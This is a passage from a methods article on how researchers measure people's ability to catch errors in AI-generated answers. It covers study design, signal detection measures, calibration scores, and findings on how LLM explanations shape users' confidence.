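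It is hard to avoid alerting participants to possible errors altogether, because the question "Is this answer right?" already suggests that it may not be. Nahar and colleagues let people like, dislike or share each answer before they rated its accuracy, so that the rating question wouldn't influence those reactions, though it could still have influenced reactions to later answers. To find out what people notice unprompted, a researcher can give them a task that uses the AI's answers and check whether the errors end up in their work. Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's also changes what they notice, because it gives them something to compare it with.

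### Novices or experts

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers. The average experiment had about 309 participants, and recruiting that many doctors or lawyers would be very expensive. About half of the papers acknowledged that their participants or tasks limited what the results could show.

Crowd workers are suitable participants if the product is for the general public and the questions are ones the public would ask. They are poor substitutes for specialists, who may recognise an error at once because they know the right answer. Specialists may still miss most errors, however. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors,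 and missed omitted facts about as often as incorrect ones.

The best participants are the people who will use the system, working on questions they would really ask it. If that allows only a few participants, a researcher can run a large test with novices to compare interfaces and a small one with experts to see whether the main result holds for them. It also helps to know how much participants already knew. Nahar and colleagues didn't ask whether people knew the answers, because the question might have made participants more careful with or without the warning, hiding the warning's effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking after the last answer, or by giving the questions to a separate group without the AI.

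### Outside lookup

Participants can't detect some errors without looking things up. Even the medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study said in 12% of their judgments that they needed to do more research. A test that doesn't allow lookup should include a "can't tell" option, or ask for a probability, so that participants don't have to guess. If the test is online, researchers also can't be sure that nobody looks things up in another window.

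Letting participants look things up is more realistic, but the result then depends on whether they check and how well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect (one that causes no visible failure). They sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

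Counting how often participants checked would have made these people look careful. If participants are allowed to look things up, researchers should record what they open or run and decide in advance which checks could reveal each error. Researchers can then distinguish participants who didn't look from those who looked in the wrong place and those who found the evidence but misunderstood it.

### Pay and time limits

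Flat pay gives participants little reason to spend extra time on a doubtful answer. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 41 mentioned only flat pay. About half offered a bonus, and most papers didn't explain how they had chosen the amounts.

A bonus for each correct judgment gives participants little reason to check answers carefully when errors are rare. Suppose a participant earns 10 cents for each correct judgment on 40 answers, two of which are wrong. Accepting every answer without reading it earns $3.80, and finding both errors adds only 20 cents.

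*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a way to correct this. The researchers paid people a bonus for choosing to solve a problem without the AI and getting it right, and set the amount so that always following the AI and always working alone would pay about the same. In the example with 40 answers, a researcher could pay 5 cents for accepting a right answer and 95 cents for catching a wrong one. Accepting everything and rejecting everything would then each earn $1.90, and only someone who could tell right answers from wrong ones would earn more.

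Such a large reward for catching errors will probably change how people behave. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward weakens the tendency to miss rare targets. Balanced pay is good for measuring discrimination, but it may therefore overstate how many errors people catch in a job that doesn't reward them for it. A study meant to predict behaviour in that job should make its pay resemble the real gains and losses as closely as possible.

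There is less evidence about time limits. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that time limits affected how strongly people shifted towards answering "no target" when targets were rare. But the tasks with short limits may have been simpler, and no limit was longer than 12 seconds, so this tells us little about how time limits affect people reading a page of text.

Without a limit, the time people spend still varies greatly between experiments. Nahar and colleagues' participants took a median of just under 16 minutes for 18 answers and some background questions, which is less than a minute per answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave their experts two hours for 12 answers. Detection rates from these two tests aren't comparable. A strict limit makes sense if users work under one, for example in a call centre. Otherwise it mainly penalises slow readers. It is better to let people take their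 time, record how long they spend on each answer and set a rule in advance for excluding those who rush. Nahar and colleagues excluded 25 people who finished in under eight minutes.

### How many people and how many errors

Suppose an AI is wrong 5% of the time and each participant judges 40 of its answers, picked at random. Participants will see two errors on average, but about 13% will see none (0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times is 0.13), so they will have no detection rate. Another 27% will see exactly one error, so their detection rate can only be 0% or 100%. A test like this can't measure individuals well, even if it has enough participants to estimate an average.

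The precision of a detection rate depends on how many wrong answers people judge, not on the total number of answers. For a detection rate of 0.70, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / *n*), where *n* is the number of judgments of wrong answers.

| Judgments of wrong answers | 95% margin | Total judgments needed if 5% are wrong | Total judgments needed if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
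| 20 | ±0.20 | 400 | 40 |
| 50 | ±0.13 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | 4,000 | 400 |

With 20 wrong answers, a measured rate of 0.70 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.90. Comparing two groups takes even more data. With 200 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.09.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI suggested diagnoses to doctors and was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations. The doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 57% of those 51, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. In other consultations, doctors didn't see the AI's suggestion, and when it was wrong, they made the same mistake 40% of the time. Many of the doctors who seemed to follow the AI into error might therefore have made that error anyway, and with so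 few cases, the difference between 57% and 40% could be chance.

The margins in the table are valid only if every judgment is independent, but judgments by the same person aren't, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. Suppose 20 people each judge ten wrong answers, and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is 0.1. Their 200 judgments then contain as much information as about 105 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.1), and the margin grows from 0.06 to 0.09.

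Judgments of the same error aren't independent either, which is easier to overlook. Suppose 100 people judge the same four wrong answers, and 95% catch the first error, 90% the second, 60% the third and 35% the fourth. The average is 70%. Treating the 400 judgments as independent gives a margin of error of less than 5 percentage points, but that margin only covers how other people would do on these four errors. If the researcher wants to know how people do on this kind of error, the four errors are a sample too, and the margin is at least 27 points. Recruiting another thousand participants would barely reduce that margin.

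Researchers often treat the participants as a sample but not the questions. Nahar and colleagues, for example, averaged over the questions each person saw and then compared people. Their result should hold for similar people, but the analysis doesn't test whether it would hold for other questions. They used 54 questions, so it is reasonably safe to assume that it would. *The Decision to Verify* used only six, so one unusual question could have had a large effect on the result.

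A study should use many different errors and give each participant a different selection. The analysis should then account for some people being better at spotting errors and some errors being easier to spot. A mixed-effects model with random effects for participants and questions does this. A researcher who can collect 200 judgments of wrong answers will usually learn more from 100 errors judged by two people each than from ten errors judged by 20 people each.

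### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a detection rate only if they know how the researchers obtained it. A report should state:

- which model and version produced the answers, whether the errors were real or planted, and how the researchers selected them, with examples;
- who decided which answers were wrong, what sources they used, how often they disagreed and what happened to disputed answers;
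- whether participants judged whole answers or particular claims;
- the share of wrong answers in the test and, if known, in ordinary use;
- what participants knew about the errors, including the exact wording of any warning, and whether they had practice or feedback;
- who the participants were and what they knew about the subject;
- whether they could look things up, and what they did look up;
- how much they earned and for what, any time limit, and how long they took;
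- the number of participants, of different right and wrong answers, and of judgments per person;
- the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, with margins that allow for both people and questions.

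## Scoring accept-or-reject judgments

Scoring accept-or-reject judgments by counting how many are correct favours people who accept everything when most of the AI's answers are right. Suppose two users judge the same 200 answers, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. User A accepts them all and scores 90%. User B rejects 14 of the wrong answers and 36 of the right ones, and scores 79%.

| | User A | User B |
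|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0 of 20 (0%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| False-alarm rate | 0 of 180 (0%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Correct judgments | 180 of 200 (90%) | 158 of 200 (79%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.75 |

User A scores 11 points higher than B on plain accuracy but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving right and wrong answers equal weight. It is the average of the share of wrong answers that the user flags and the share of right answers that the user accepts. B gets (0.70 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.75. A, who accepts everything, gets 0.50, as would someone who rejected everything.

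Only 14 of B's 50 flags (28%) are correct. This percentage matters to whoever has to follow up the flags, but it is a poor measure of B's ability because it depends heavily on the base rate of errors.

Balanced accuracy still depends partly on how readily a user flags answers. Suppose User C flags only 8 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. C's balanced accuracy is 0.675, which is lower than B's, but C's plain accuracy is 89.5%, which is much higher. C may be as good as B at telling right answers from wrong ones, but need to be more suspicious of an answer before flagging it.

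Two very different habits can also produce the same balanced accuracy. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two language models that had to decide whether a request called for an external tool. The models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. If two groups of users differed in this way, one would need to flag more answers and the other fewer, but balanced accuracy wouldn't show which group needed which change.

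### The signal detection model

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from their readiness to report one of them. It dates from the 1950s and grew out of engineers' work on signals in noisy communication channels. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect AI errors, including unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. (For unfairness, researchers first have to choose a standard of what counts as unfair.)

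The model assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the user. This single number combines everything the user noticed, such as an odd figure, a vague source or a clash with something they already knew. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine and some right answers look odd. A plot of the suspicion scores would show two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. The simplest version of the model gives both curves the same width, or standard deviation.

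The user flags an answer when their suspicion exceeds some threshold. The detection rate is the share of the wrong-answer curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the right-answer curve above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), catching more errors while raising fewer false alarms requires reducing the overlap between the curves.

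Researchers can't observe anyone's suspicion, but they can calculate the distances from the two rates. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation higher, so z(0.84) ≈ 1. The function is NORM.S.INV in Excel and qnorm in R.

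User B flagged 20% of the right answers, so B's threshold is 0.842 standard deviations above the average suspicion for right answers. B flagged 70% of the wrong answers, so the threshold is 0.524 standard deviations below the average for wrong answers. The two averages are therefore 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 standard deviations apart. This distance, called d′ ("d prime"), is the model's measure of discrimination:

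d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.70) − z(0.20) ≈ 1.37

A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A user with no bias toward accepting or rejecting would judge 69% of each kind correctly at a d′ of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3.

The criterion, c, measures response bias. It is the distance from the point halfway between the two averages to the user's threshold:

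c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] ≈ 0.16

A positive c means that the user leans towards accepting answers, and a negative c means that they lean towards flagging them. B leans slightly towards accepting. User C has a d′ of 1.39 and a c of 0.95, so C discriminates about as well as B but is much more reluctant to flag answers.

These figures are less precise than they look. The standard error of d′ is approximately the square root of

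H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m × φ(z(F))²)

where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, *n* and *m* are the numbers of wrong and right answers, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For B this gives 0.31, so the 95% margin is about ±0.6, even if every judgment is independent. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the 20 wrong answers. The margin for c is half as wide, at ±0.3, so B may have no leaning at all.

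### What a warning changes

Suppose B sees a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and then flags 17 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14. B's detection rate has risen from 70% to 85%, but whether B has become better at detecting errors also depends on how many right answers B now flags.

| | No warning | Warning makes B flag more of everything | Warning helps B tell answers apart |
|---|---|---|---|
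| Wrong answers flagged | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 36 of 180 | 67 of 180 | 36 of 180 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.88 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.36 | −0.10 |

In the middle column, B has only lowered the threshold. B catches more errors but also raises 31 more false alarms, and d′ does not change. In the last column, B catches the same extra errors without any extra false alarms, and d′ rises. Both warnings would look equally successful in a study that reported only detection rates.

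A reduced ability to detect faults and a changed response bias call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually their response bias has changed, so measures meant to restore their ability to see faults would fail. They also describe radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images with a low threshold first, and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

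The same calculation clarifies the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which fuller explanations raised the share of correct decisions. With the plainest interface, d′ and c were both 0.31. With the fullest, d′ was 0.38 and c was 0.56. Discrimination was poor with both and hardly changed, while the leaning towards acceptance nearly doubled. These figures are rough because they come from group averages.

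Averaging people's rates before calculating d′ usually makes them look worse at discriminating than they are. For example, two users might each have a d′ of 2, one with a c of −1 and the other with a c of 1. The first rejects 98% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones, while the second rejects 50% of wrong answers and 2% of correct ones. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. Calculating d′ for each person and then averaging is better, provided that each person judges enough wrong answers.

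### What counts as a hit, and what c can be compared with

Signal detection papers call a correct "yes" a hit, and they differ on what "yes" means. Here a hit is flagging a wrong answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, instead count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Under that convention, B's hit rate is 80% and false-alarm rate is 30%. The value of d′ is still 1.37, but c becomes −0.16, and a negative c now means a leaning to accept. Anyone comparing two papers has to check this first, or they may conclude that gullible users are suspicious ones. (Berger and colleagues' rates also cover only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI, because they are modelling how people take advice.)

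The zero point of c can differ too. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures c from the average of the "no signal" curve instead of from the midpoint, which for B would give 0.84 instead of 0.16. Other papers report β, the height of the wrong-answer curve at the threshold divided by the height of the right-answer curve there. B's β is 1.24, where 1 is neutral and higher values mean a tendency to accept. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many researchers now prefer c, partly because β changes with d′ and c doesn't.

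Values of c aren't comparable between tests with different errors, even when they're calculated with the same formula. Dong and colleagues make this point about benchmarks for language models, and it also applies to people. Suppose a user always flags 20% of right answers. If the errors in one test are blatant and d′ is 2.5, the midpoint lies above the user's threshold and c is −0.41. In another test, with subtle errors and a d′ of 0.8, the midpoint lies below the threshold and c is 0.44. The user seems inclined to reject in the first test and to accept in the second, even though their threshold is the same. When the right answers are similar in both tests, comparing false-alarm rates is a safer way to see whether the threshold moved.

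A single test can also mix subtle and blatant errors. Landy describes the equivalent in perception research, where signals of several strengths appear in random order. Each strength has its own detection rate and d′, but all share one false-alarm rate because people can't choose a threshold to suit a signal they haven't yet identified. Researchers can likewise report a separate d′ for each type of AI error.

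### Rates of 0% or 100%

d′ and c are undefined for User A because z(0) is negative infinity. They are also undefined for anyone who catches every error or never raises a false alarm, which is common when people see only a few wrong answers.

Landy describes two corrections. One adds half a judgment to each of the two cells in the row with the extreme rate. The other, which Hautus proposed in 1995 and Landy reports as less biased, adds half a judgment to all four cells, even when neither rate is extreme. The corrected detection rate is then (hits + 0.5) / (number of wrong answers + 1), and the corrected false-alarm rate is (false alarms + 0.5) / (number of correct answers + 1). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the second correction.

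However, this correction gives User A a d′ of 0.79, even though A treated every answer the same. The detection rate becomes 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/181, or 0.3%. A appears able to spot errors only because there were nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. Adding amounts proportional to each row's size (here 0.1 to both cells for wrong answers and 0.9 to both cells for right ones) gives a d′ of 0. That still doesn't show that A can't spot errors, since A may have noticed some and accepted them anyway.

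When a test contains few AI errors, the correction can also affect the score more than the user's performance does. *New improved gamma* discusses a common rule that changes a hit rate of 10 out of 10 to 95%, but 5 out of 5 to 90%. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, a user who caught every error would get a d′ of 2.49 on a test with 10 errors and 2.12 on a test with 5.

A mixed-effects probit model largely avoids these problems. It uses whether an answer is wrong to predict whether a user flags it, and the coefficient for "wrong" is d′. The model estimates all users' rates together, so a perfect score, such as three errors caught out of three, doesn't need an arbitrary correction. If the test contains only a handful of errors, however, no method will estimate d′ precisely.

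A "can't tell" option creates a different gap in the data. *Socially fluent AI* keeps "not sure" responses out of both categories. In one of the medical datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, uncertain diagnoses counted as incorrect, and in another they randomly assigned judgments at the exact midpoint of a confidence slider. Leaving unsure responses out may inflate the scores of people who judge only the easy cases, while counting them as incorrect penalises people for admitting doubt. If an unsure user would check the answer in practice, it makes sense to count the response as a flag. Otherwise researchers should calculate d′ once with the unsure responses as flags and once with them as acceptances, and report how many there were.

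### When the two curves differ in width

Stanislaw and Todorov state two conditions for d′ to be independent of response bias. Suspicion must follow a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, and the two curves must have the same standard deviation. They consider the second condition particularly doubtful. It may well fail for AI answers, because errors range from absurd to almost invisible, which could make suspicion vary more among wrong answers than among right ones.

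Suppose that the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones, and that the average is 2 higher for wrong answers. A user who flags half of the right answers will catch 84% of the errors, which gives a d′ of 1.0. If the same user raises the threshold until only 2.3% of right answers exceed it, they will catch 50% of the errors, and d′ will be 2.0 even though only the threshold has changed. A warning that only made people quicker to flag answers would therefore lower d′ and seem to harm their discrimination.

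Researchers can't tell from accept-or-reject data whether the curves have equal widths, because the equal-width model fits any single pair of rates perfectly. To check, they need confidence ratings, which show how a user would perform at several thresholds. They can also use the ratings to calculate AUC, a measure that doesn't require equal widths. Without ratings, a difference in d′ between two groups is fairly safe to interpret if it is large and the groups have similar values of c, but not if it is small and their values of c differ greatly.

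### Costs and the best criterion

A neutral criterion can still be a poor one. Whether B's behaviour is better than A's depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A misses 20 errors, while B misses 6 and raises 36 false alarms. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, B does better only when 6*k* + 36 is less than 20*k*, or when *k* is above about 2.6. *k* may be lower than that for someone asking a chatbot for film trivia.

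Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general formula for the threshold with the best average outcome. In the terms used here, it is:

best β = (share of right answers / share of wrong answers) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed error)

The penalty for a false alarm is how much worse it is to flag a right answer than to accept it, and the penalty for a missed error is how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to flag it. Dividing the natural logarithm of the best β by d′ gives the best c.

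For example, suppose that checking a flagged answer takes 10 minutes and always settles whether it is right, while repairing the damage from a missed error takes 180 minutes. A false alarm wastes 10 minutes. Missing an error instead of catching it loses 170 minutes, the repair time minus the time for the check, which is 17 times as much as a false alarm wastes. The table gives the best criterion for someone with B's d′ in this case and some others.

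| Wrong answers | Cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best c | Errors caught | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.61 | 18% | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 17 | −0.47 | 87% | 41% |
| 2% | 17 | 0.77 | 46% | 7% |

Plain accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, so the first row shows what it rewards. A user with B's ability who maximized accuracy would let through more than four fifths of the errors and score 91%, barely more than A. In the third row, flagging two fifths of the right answers saves time overall, though it looks excessive. Over 200 answers, checking and repairs would take about 60 hours for A, 26 for B and 23 for a user with the best criterion.

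The last row shows why a low detection rate in everyday use isn't always a failing. When only 2% of answers are wrong, someone who discriminates as well as B does best by rejecting so few answers that they miss more than half of the errors. If that is unacceptable, they need a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones, because asking them to be more careful will mainly produce false alarms.

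In the earlier example, 5% of answers were wrong, and users earned 5 cents for accepting a right answer and 95 cents for catching a wrong one. The formula also shows why this pay is balanced. Right answers are 19 times as common as wrong ones, but catching a wrong one pays 19 times as much, so the best β is 1 and the best c is 0.

Landy reports that when one kind of trial is more common or one kind of mistake more serious, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. They also seem especially poor at choosing a threshold when the thing they are looking for is very rare. Airport baggage screeners have this problem: weapons are rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one could be disastrous, which favours a low one. People reviewing AI-written legal filings or drug doses face much the same problem. Before saying that users are too trusting, researchers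 should therefore estimate how serious each kind of mistake is and the base rate of errors, calculate the best criterion from these, and compare the users' criterion with it rather than with zero.

### Asking where the error is

A verdict can be correct for the wrong reason. B flagged 36 correct answers, so some of B's 14 correct flags may also have come from mistaken suspicions. If B flagged an answer because of a date that was actually right and missed a wrong dose in the same answer, the flag would still count as a caught error.

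Asking users to locate the error is useful when an answer contains several claims, or when users will have to correct the answer rather than discard it. A programmer who senses that something is wrong with 300 lines of code but can't say where still has most of the work to do. It also helps when a test compares explanations, since an explanation might make people generally uneasy without leading them to the mistake. An accept-or-reject judgment is enough when the answer is one word or when users can only choose whether to use it.

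Users can mark a passage or choose from a numbered list of claims. In a skin cancer study by Chanda and colleagues, described by Berger and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed each lesion, stated their confidence, chose reasons from a set list and marked the relevant regions of the image. Omissions have no location in the text, so users need a box to describe what is missing.

The extra question can change the verdicts. If flagging an answer takes more work than accepting it, people will flag fewer answers, and c will rise. One solution is to record a final verdict first, then ask everyone to mark the claim they find most doubtful, whether or not they accepted the answer. This keeps the effort equal and can reveal users who noticed the error but didn't think it serious enough to reject the answer.

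Researchers should decide in advance how close a mark must be to the error to count as correct, and calculate how often guessing would succeed. If an answer has ten sentences and one error, choosing a sentence at random finds the error 10% of the time. Researchers should calculate d′ from the verdicts alone, because a false alarm has no correct location, and report the share of errors located separately. If B flagged 14 of 20 errors and correctly located 9 of those 14, the detection rate would be 70% and the share of errors both flagged and located would be 45%.

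## Scoring users' stated confidence

Confidence ratings contain more information than right-or-wrong verdicts, but studies differ in what they ask users to rate. Only a rating of confidence in the AI's answer measures error detection directly.

### What the confidence is about

| What the user judges | Typical question | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | How likely is it that this answer is right? | Whether the user can detect the AI's errors |
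| The user's own final answer | How sure are you of your answer? | Whether users know when they have gone wrong, with or without the AI's help |
| The user's total score | How many of the 20 did you get right? | Whether users overestimate their performance overall |
| The AI's state of mind | How confident did the AI seem? | How users read the AI's manner |

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants about the AI's answer before having them choose their own. This order is safer because people tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

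A user's confidence in their final answer is the same as their confidence in the AI's answer only if they accept the AI's answer. Suppose a user is certain that the AI's answer to a four-option question is wrong, and picks another option with 60% confidence. A researcher who records only the 60% can tell only that the user's confidence in the AI's answer was between 0% and 40%. If the question has two options, the researcher can calculate it exactly, because 60% for one option leaves 40% for the other.

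A forecast of the total score contains even less information about particular errors. A user who forecasts 13 right answers out of 20 and gets 13 has made a perfect forecast, but may not know which seven were wrong.

People's impressions of an AI's confidence can also mislead because an AI may seem sure of an answer that the user knows is wrong. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, 113 people watched a robot and another person decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a striped pattern. The same process generated both sets of choices, so they were equally fast and accurate, but on a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. In a later experiment, people first saw one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. They continued to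 rate the first as more confident when the two performed equally well. These ratings partly reflect what people already believe about an AI, so they are a poor guide to whether someone has noticed a particular mistake.

Researchers can compare users' confidence with the share of right answers only if the ratings are probabilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) used a scale from 0 for a pure guess to 100 for total certainty. The task had four possible answers, so a rating of 0 meant a 25% chance of being right. Ratings like these can show whether people were more confident when they were right, but they can't be compared with the share of right answers. Asking for the percentage chance that the answer is right avoids the problem.

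### Three scores for the same judgments

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the judgments into groups with similar confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. In each group they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its sign. Then they average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

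ECE = sum over groups of (judgments in group / all judgments) × |average confidence − share right|

AUC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, depends on both calibration and discrimination. Each answer counts as 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared difference between that number and the user's stated probability that the answer was right, so lower is better. A user who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

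Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. User X reports 60% confidence that each answer is right, while User Y reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 70% in every wrong one.

| | User X | User Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.34 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | (0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24 | (0.6 × 0.1²) + (0.4 × 0.7²) = 0.202 |

X is perfectly calibrated and Y is badly overconfident. But if each could check only 40 answers, Y could find all 40 errors, while X would have to choose at random and would find about 16. A study that reports only ECE therefore doesn't show whether users can tell which answers are wrong.

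A high AUC doesn't guarantee that users will catch errors in practice, either. If Y rejects only answers that seem more likely wrong than right, Y will accept all 100, because Y gave even the wrong ones 70%. Someone who knows Y's record can still find all the errors by treating 90% as "right" and 70% as "wrong". No such correction helps X. Li and Steyvers make the same point about AI systems, whose developers can often recalibrate confidence scores afterwards but usually have to change the model or its training to improve discrimination.

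Y has a better Brier score than X here, but better discrimination doesn't always lead to a better Brier score. A user who stated 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one would also have an AUC of 1, but a Brier score of 0.36, much worse than X's. Brier scores also aren't comparable between tests with different error rates. If the model were right 95% of the time, a user who stated 95% confidence in every answer would score 0.0475 without detecting any errors.

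The Brier score is nevertheless the best of the three for deciding how much to pay participants, because they minimise their expected penalty by reporting their true confidence. Someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%. Paying participants for a low ECE would encourage them to behave like X.

### Small samples, groups and ties

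ECE is unreliable for individual users. If a perfectly calibrated user makes 40 judgments, spread evenly over ten confidence bins, their ECE will average about 0.16 rather than zero. Each bin has only four judgments, so the share of right answers will usually differ from the stated confidence by chance. For this reason, Steyvers and colleagues, who had 40 judgments per person, calculated ECE for groups of participants.

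ECE also depends on how confidence levels are grouped. If a researcher put all of Y's judgments into one group from 50% to 100%, the average confidence would be 82% and the share of right answers 60%, so ECE would fall from 0.34 to 0.22. This happens because errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide group. Since ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, researchers should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when users are overconfident overall (+0.22 for Y).

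Estimating a user's AUC precisely requires enough right answers and enough wrong ones. If a user with a true AUC of 0.6 judges 20 of each, the usual approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.18, so the result would be compatible with guessing. With 38 right answers and two wrong ones, the margin is about ±0.38. AUC is undefined for anyone who sees only right answers or only wrong ones.

Ties are easy to mishandle when calculating AUC, which should count each one as half. Suppose a user gives three right answers confidence ratings of 90%, 70% and 70%, and two wrong answers 70% and 40%. Of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in four and the same confidence in two, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives no credit for ties, which would make AUC 0.67 here and 0 instead of 0.5 for User X.

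Coarse confidence scales produce many ties. When users can say only "right" or "wrong", AUC equals balanced accuracy, which was 0.75 for User B in the previous section. If B's suspicion follows the equal-width bell curves used to calculate d′, a fine-grained scale would give an AUC of about 0.83 with no change in B's ability. AUCs from different scales can therefore differ even when users are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

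### What users could tell from an LLM's explanations

Steyvers and colleagues used ECE and AUC to compare users' confidence in an LLM's answers with the LLM's own confidence. They call the difference in ECE the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. They recruited 301 participants online in the United States, and each participant judged 40 answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. These models date from 2022 to 2024.

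For the trivia questions, which had no multiple-choice options, the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking GPT-4o mini whether its own answer was true and taking the probability it assigned to "true".

In the main experiment, 122 participants read the LLMs' default explanations. In a second experiment, 179 others read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The matched-wording rows below include only those judgments from the second experiment where the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence.

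| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| ECE: the model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: users, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: the model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: users, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
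| AUC: users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, users had an AUC of about 0.59. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, roughly the same as the car buyers' d′. On the multiple-choice questions, users' calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence.

People's self-rated knowledge of a topic made little difference to how well their confidence scored. Those who rated their knowledge above 50% had an AUC of 0.600 on GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for those who rated it lower, and there was no good evidence that this difference was real. The two groups' ECEs were almost identical.

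Longer explanations raised users' confidence but did not help them find the errors. In the second experiment, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Confidence was highest with the long explanations and lowest with the nine-word version. The average AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, with moderate statistical evidence that length did not affect AUC. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people treated length as a sign of quality instead of following the argument.

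Users gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones to answers that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to answers that began "I am sure". Because users responded to these phrases, matching the phrases to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why default explanations sound surer than the model's own probabilities warrant. One is that developers train LLMs on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones. The other is that once a model has stated an answer, it may produce whatever text best supports it. They didn't test either idea in their experiments.

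### How far these figures can be trusted

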